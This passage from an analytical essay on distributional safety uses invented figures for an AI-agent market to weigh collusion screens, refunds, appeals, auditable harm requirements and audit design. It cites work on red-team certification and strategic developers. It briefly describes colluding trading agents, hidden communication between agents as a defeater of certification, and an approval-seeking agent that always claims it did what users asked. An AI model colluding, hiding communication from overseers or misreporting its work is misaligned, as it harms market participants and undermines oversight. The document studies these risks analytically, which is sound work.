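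This objection is correct, and accounting for it makes the argument clearer. The operator and the newcomer agree that she was harmed, but disagree about whether deterring the colluders justifies the harm. Their disagreement still depends on whose losses count, what to compare those losses with and what people deserve, so the premises can stay as they are.

Another objection, also true, is that deterrence is a matter of fact. An experiment can show whether the threat changed the colluders' conduct without relying on an ethical theory. Evidence can therefore defeat a justification. If the colluders keep trying to fix prices and the operator merely blocks them, nobody can justify the newcomers' losses by appealing to deterrence, though someone might justify them by appealing to the blocking.

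In simulations by Aiersilan and Savitt, charging scripted agents for the harm they caused left toxicity unchanged, so deterrence could not justify the charge in that setting. A retributivist might still want those who cause harm to pay for it, whether or not they improve. The result does not decide between retribution and the other remaining justifications.

A more worrying objection is that if every verdict depends on a framework, an operator can choose whichever framework justifies its rule. Verdicts do depend on frameworks, but that doesn't make them all equally good. An operator who counts only the effects on agents has to explain to the buyers why their losses don't matter, and the fact that buyers don't pay the operator's fees is a bad reason to ignore those losses.

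Some rules also fail under every theory in the table. Suppose the screen misses all the colluders and flags ten honest newcomers, whose incomes each fall from 6 to 1 while everyone else's stay the same. Total income falls by 50, the poorest become poorer, and the people who lose have done nothing to deserve it or to forfeit their rights. The operator could not justify the screen to them before or after it ran, and only a theory that gave newcomers no standing would permit it.

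Changing the rule can also reduce the disagreement between the theories. Refunding the 6 that each misflagged newcomer loses would cost 60 a week, and established traders and buyers gain 210 from the end of collusion. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay about 0.29 and keep about 0.71 of the gain. All thirty newcomers would then have 7, compared with 6 before the rule. Total income would still be 2,350, and the sum of −1 ÷ income would be −27.83, better than the −28.17 of the unregulated market. Even after the flags were known, the newcomers would have no complaint about money, although a refund that arrives weeks late is little use to someone who cannot pay her rent. The operator would also need an appeals process to find its mistakes. A supporter of maximin who counted the colluders would still reject the rule because they earn 4. An operator who counted only agents would also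 reject it, because the agents' total income would be 893 instead of 980.

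## Writing a requirement that states its value judgements

If a rule only forbids any group from bearing a disproportionate share of harm, an operator can choose the baseline and the groups after seeing the results. A requirement that other people can check has to specify five things in advance: who has standing, the baseline, the groups to compare, the test and its threshold, and how to count losses from sanctions. People will still disagree about these choices, but they will be able to identify which ones they dispute.

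### A requirement for the market

One version for the invented market could read:

1. Standing: the losses of all 100 traders and all 150 buyers count. Losses to an AI agent for its own sake do not.
2. Baseline: the assessor measures losses from what each person would have in a market with neither collusion nor false flags.
3. Groups: the assessor compares buyers, established traders, new traders and proven colluders. It also divides honest traders by capital, by the AI model their agents use, and by combinations of the two, using records made before the rule took effect.
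4. Test: over each quarter of 13 weeks, no group may lose more than 0.5 a week on average, and no individual more than 2. Total harm must also be lower than it would be without the rule.
5. Sanctions: if an investigation separate from the screen finds that a trader's agent colluded, a published fine of up to 2 a week does not count towards these limits, though the assessor still reports it. All other losses from sanctions count in full.

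Both screens fail, because new traders lose an average of 2 under the original and 0.9 under the better one. To meet the group limit, a screen may misflag no more than one newcomer in twelve each week, which engineers can test. The individual limit allows at most four wrongly penalised weeks in a quarter. If false flags fall at random, about one newcomer a quarter would reach five such weeks under the better screen, compared with about one every three years at a rate of one in twelve. A newcomer who thinks even four weeks is too many can now dispute that number.

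The unregulated market also fails, because collusion costs every honest participant 1 a week. The operator therefore cannot comply by doing nothing.

Changing one part at a time shows which choices matter:

| Part | Different choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only traders | The verdicts stay the same, but collusion's cost to buyers goes unrecorded |
| Baseline | Income without the rule | The unregulated market passes automatically |
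| Groups | Merge new and established traders | The better screen meets the group limit, because the average loss falls to well under 0.5 |
| Test | Raise the group limit to 1 | The better screen and the unregulated market both meet it |
| Sanctions | Count the colluders' fine | Any rule that costs them 2 a week fails |

### A redesign that more theories accept

Suppose the operator adds an appeal procedure that reviews each flag before the penalty takes effect. New traders' income returns to 7 a week, and the procedure costs each established trader 0.2. The market's total income rises to 648 + 210 + 40 + 1,500 = 2,398.

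| Measure (invented figures) | Without the rule | Original rule | With appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum of incomes | 2,330 | 2,350 | 2,398 |
| Sum of square roots of income | 757.9 | 760.4 | 770.9 |
| Sum of −1 ÷ income | −28.17 | −28.95 | −27.34 |
| Lowest group income, everyone | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest group income, colluders excluded | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The original rule was acceptable under only one of the two priority weightings, but this one is acceptable under both. It also meets the five-part requirement, since established traders lose only 0.2 and the colluders' loss of 2 is the published fine. Appeals work better than the refunds considered earlier because a timely appeal lets an honest trader keep selling, while a refund only moves money between people.

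As with the refunds, the rule fails maximin only if the colluders count, and the traders' incomes alone still total less with the rule (898) than without it (980). This failure lasts only until the colluders have paid the fine for their past conduct, because they would then earn 6.

These figures assume that appeals correct every mistake in time. If appeals correct only half, new traders average 6, the same as without the rule. Meeting the group limit of 0.5 would require correcting three-quarters of the mistakes. Guilty traders can also appeal. If the screen catches 80 per cent of colluders but a quarter of those win their appeals, only 60 per cent face a penalty. The fine needed to deter a gain of 16 then rises from 20 to about 27, even if no false flags remain.

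### Who decides which agents are adversarial

It is reasonable to exempt some losses caused by sanctions, because otherwise colluders could block any fine by pointing out that it harms them. But the exemption also lets whoever decides which agents are colluding, or "adversarial", exclude a group's losses from the assessment.

In the SWARM simulator, the programmer writes each agent's script and so knows which agents are adversarial. A market operator has to infer it. Suppose the original screen catches all ten colluders and misflags ten newcomers, and the assessor measures losses from the honest market:

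| Losses left out of the assessment | Colluders' losses | New traders' losses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Those of proven colluders | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Those of everyone flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a flag is enough for the exemption, the operator can report that its rule harmed nobody. It could report the same even if the screen misflagged all thirty newcomers, so a less accurate screen would not increase the reported harm. The operator need not be dishonest, because if it trusts its screen, it will believe that the people it flagged were colluders.

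Reporting the total with and without the exemption is an easy safeguard. If the two totals differ greatly, readers can see that the result depends on the label and ask how the operator assigned it.

The operator should also publish its error rates for each group, but successful appeals reveal only some of its errors. If three of the ten misflagged newcomers appeal and win, the false-flag rate among newcomers appears to be 10 per cent instead of 33. Newcomers probably have less time and money for appeals than established traders, so rates based on appeals would understate the errors most for newcomers, the group harmed most. An outside investigator could avoid this by checking a random sample of flags, whether or not the traders appeal.

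Appeals work better if someone other than the operator decides them and the trader can see the evidence. A colluder could use some of that evidence to evade the screen, so it may be better to show traders the suspicious transactions but not the screen's exact thresholds. A label should also apply only to particular conduct over a particular period. Otherwise, a trader who colluded once could lose all protection from later mistakes.

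### Certifying a rule

In the game experiments described earlier, a rule's safety depended on which models were playing, so an operator should test a rule with the agents that will use it. *Institutional Red-Teaming* proposes a certification procedure for this. The assessor measures the deployment's resources and goals, runs trials under each candidate rule, and rejects any rule whose rates of collapse or exploitation exceed stated limits. The average number of survivors must also stay above a stated minimum.

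The certificate comes with a list of "defeaters", circumstances that would undermine it, such as hidden communication between agents, a model update or a changed prompt. After deployment, the operator must watch for losses that repeatedly fall on the same class of agent, and recertify the rule after changing the rule, the model or the prompt.

Whoever uses the procedure must set the limits, so it still needs value judgements. It also defines exploitation narrowly, as the elimination of an agent singled out by its rank in resources when the survivors could have met the group's goal. A newcomer who loses a week's income to a false flag would not count as exploited. An operator could keep the trials and the monitoring but replace these limits with the five-part requirement.

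### An audit with the wrong weights

An agent can pass an audit while making a community worse off by the community's own standards. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model where people choose between two AI agents.

One agent seeks approval and always claims to have done what its user asked. The other scores each of its options for four kinds of harm (greed, ego, aggression and deceit) and chooses the one with the lowest weighted total. Its options always include both refusing and doing exactly what the user asked, so its choice never scores worse than either.

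The community may weight the harms differently from the audit. Suppose the audited agent causes 2 units less harm from deceit than the approval-seeking agent, but 3 units more from greed. If the audit weights deceit at 1 and greed at 0.2, it records an improvement of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. If the community weights both at 1, it is worse off by 3 − 2 = 1.

Lewis-Sandy treats each set of weights as an arrow and derives the angle between them beyond which the audit no longer guarantees a benefit to the community:

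tan(critical angle) = (improvement along the audit's arrow) ÷ (change at right angles to it).

A change at right angles to the audit's arrow doesn't affect the audit's score. In this example, the audit's and the community's arrows are about 34 degrees apart, which is more than the critical angle of about 22 degrees. A loss is therefore possible but not certain, because the critical angle is calculated for the case where the community's weights differ from the audit's in the worst possible direction.

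A harmful agent of this kind spreads only if its users find it much more useful than its rival. In the model, people switch after comparing their experience with that of others. Once everyone uses the audited agent, nobody has a different experience to compare, so the community keeps using it even if it does harm.

The model assumes that people can eventually tell when an agent failed them, that they talk about it, that the community's memory of harm never fades, and that its resources only run down. Lewis-Sandy proves results about this model but does not test them on real agents or users. The model shows no correction partly because it contains no regulator or appeals body that could change the audit's weights.

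Adjusting the weights to match the community's would help but would not ensure distributional safety, because the model measures the community's welfare with its members' average weights and does not record which members are harmed. An audit that used exactly those average weights could still approve an agent that harmed a small group.

### An audit that developers can anticipate

An auditor also has to decide how closely to examine each group, and a developer who knows the plan can respond to it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, study this problem for audits that use differential privacy. This method protects people's privacy by adding enough random noise to published statistics that one person's record has little effect on them. The auditor divides a fixed privacy budget among the statistics, and those given a larger share get less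 noise.

The auditor also divides its capacity for follow-up investigations. A statistic's observability is its share of that capacity multiplied by how informative it remains after the noise. The developer sees the plan and chooses how much effort to spend on reducing each group's harm. It minimises

sum of (observability × remaining harm) + cost of the effort.

The auditor instead minimises

sum of (welfare weight × (1 − observability) × remaining harm).

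In one of their examples, three groups each start with a harm of 1, but the auditor gives the first group three times the weight of the others. If the auditor divides its attention equally, the developer reduces harm to about 0.84 in every group. If the auditor concentrates on the first group, harm falls to 0.69 in that group but only to 0.95 in each of the others. Compared with equal attention, this improves the auditor's measure by about 17 per cent, but it also raises the unweighted total from about 2.51 to 2.59 and leaves two of the three groups worse off. Whether concentrating on the first group is an improvement therefore depends entirely on the weights.

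Burnat and Davidson prove that giving each group attention in proportion to its harm is not always optimal, though it may seem fairer. In their counterexample, two groups have equal harm and equal weight, so a proportional auditor divides everything evenly. Noise obscures the second group's statistic more than the first's. At an even split, moving a little privacy budget from the first group to the second would improve the second statistic more than it would worsen the first, and it would lower the auditor's measure even after the developer responds.

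This is a single counterexample, so proportional auditing may still be best in other cases. In the model, the developer cannot tamper with the published statistics, knows the auditor's plan and responds perfectly to it in a single round. In preliminary simulations, an audit plan designed around the developer's response did better than an equal split, by 5 to 14 per cent when the groups had equal weights and 20 to 44 per cent when they did not. Burnat and Davidson say that nobody has tested whether real developers behave this way.

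Publishing error rates by group could create the same problem in the invented market. If newcomers' error rates were much noisier than established traders', an operator trying to look good would have more reason to fix the errors affecting established traders. The auditor could spend more on measuring newcomers' error rates, or keep its plan for follow-up checks secret.

### Taxes learned for different objectives

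*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to have AI design economic policy, shows how much depends on the choice of objective. It simulated an economy in which agents with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses. Each agent learned by trial and error to increase its own utility, which rose with income and fell with work. Meanwhile, an AI planner learned to set tax rates for seven income brackets, with the revenue shared among the agents.

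The planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity was total income, and equality was 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. The learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher on this objective than the next best system, which used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The learned taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with no taxes.

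Zheng and colleagues note that the planner could pursue other objectives, such as the plain sum of utilities or the welfare of the poorest agent. In their experiment with human participants, whether the AI's taxes outperformed Saez's depended on the measure. The two did about equally well on equality times productivity, but the AI's taxes did better on a measure that gave more weight to people with lower incomes.

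The peer-reviewed version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) trained planners for two objectives, one called "utilitarian" and the other equality times productivity. The Saez taxes always beat a version of the US federal schedule on the first, but often lost to it on the second. With four agents, the planners learned similar taxes for both objectives, but with ten agents the taxes differed. A reader who knew only the name "utilitarian" would miss a value judgement in that objective. It weighted each agent's utility by the inverse of its income before tax, so it gave the poor priority in a way that Bentham's sum of utilities does not.

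Equality times productivity would also fail to reflect the newcomers' loss in the invented market. Under the original rule, it rises from about 2,104 to 2,127 even though the newcomers become poorer, because the colluders no longer earn far more than everyone else and the market becomes slightly more equal overall.

Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for real-world use because the simulation leaves out many of the choices people face. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax policies depends on the welfare measure and may not hold if people respond in ways the model omits.

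### Choosing among ethical theories

Someone still has to choose the numbers in the requirement, and the theories behind them conflict. One approach is to act only when the action is acceptable under every theory on an agreed list. This avoids having to decide which theory is correct, and it gives operators a reason to look for improvements such as the appeal procedure. But it favours whatever is already in place, because a change can be blocked under any one theory. If the list included a maximin rule that counted the colluders, even the version with appeals would be blocked, and 240 people would go on losing 1 a week to collusion. Choosing which theories belong on the list is also a value judgement.

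Another approach weights each theory by the assessor's credence in it, meaning how likely the assessor thinks it is to be correct. A theory with low credence then affects the result but can't automatically block a rule. The main difficulty is that the theories have no common unit. Suppose an assessor gives equal credence to the square-root measure and the measure based on −1 ÷ income. The original rule raises the first by about 2.5 and lowers the second by about 0.8, so the weighted result is positive. Multiplying the second measure by ten would not change how it ranks outcomes, but it would make the weighted result negative.

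An assessor could rescale the measures so that each has the same gap between the best and worst options, but adding or removing an option would change the scale. A Kantian who forbids penalties without a finding of guilt might not supply a number. The version with appeals avoids the scaling problem for the two priority measures because both improve, so any positive weights give the same answer.

The remaining approach is to let the people affected decide, through a vote or a body that represents them. They have to live under the rule, and a fair procedure may give the losers a reason to accept a result they dislike. This approach could also help with the problem in Lewis-Sandy's model, where an auditor can learn the community's weights only through surveys, deliberation or observing people's choices.

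A majority can still vote to put the losses on a minority, which is what distributional safety is supposed to prevent. If everyone in the invented market voted for whichever rule gave them more income, the original rule would win by 210 votes to 40, with all thirty newcomers against it. Limits on group and individual losses could protect them, but someone would have to set those limits before the vote and also decide who may vote, which is again a question of standing.

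The most practical course for an operator is probably to look first for a redesign that most of the theories accept, then put the remaining choices to a vote within such limits. New traders would need a real say in setting the limits, because a majority that sets them alone could make them too weak to matter.
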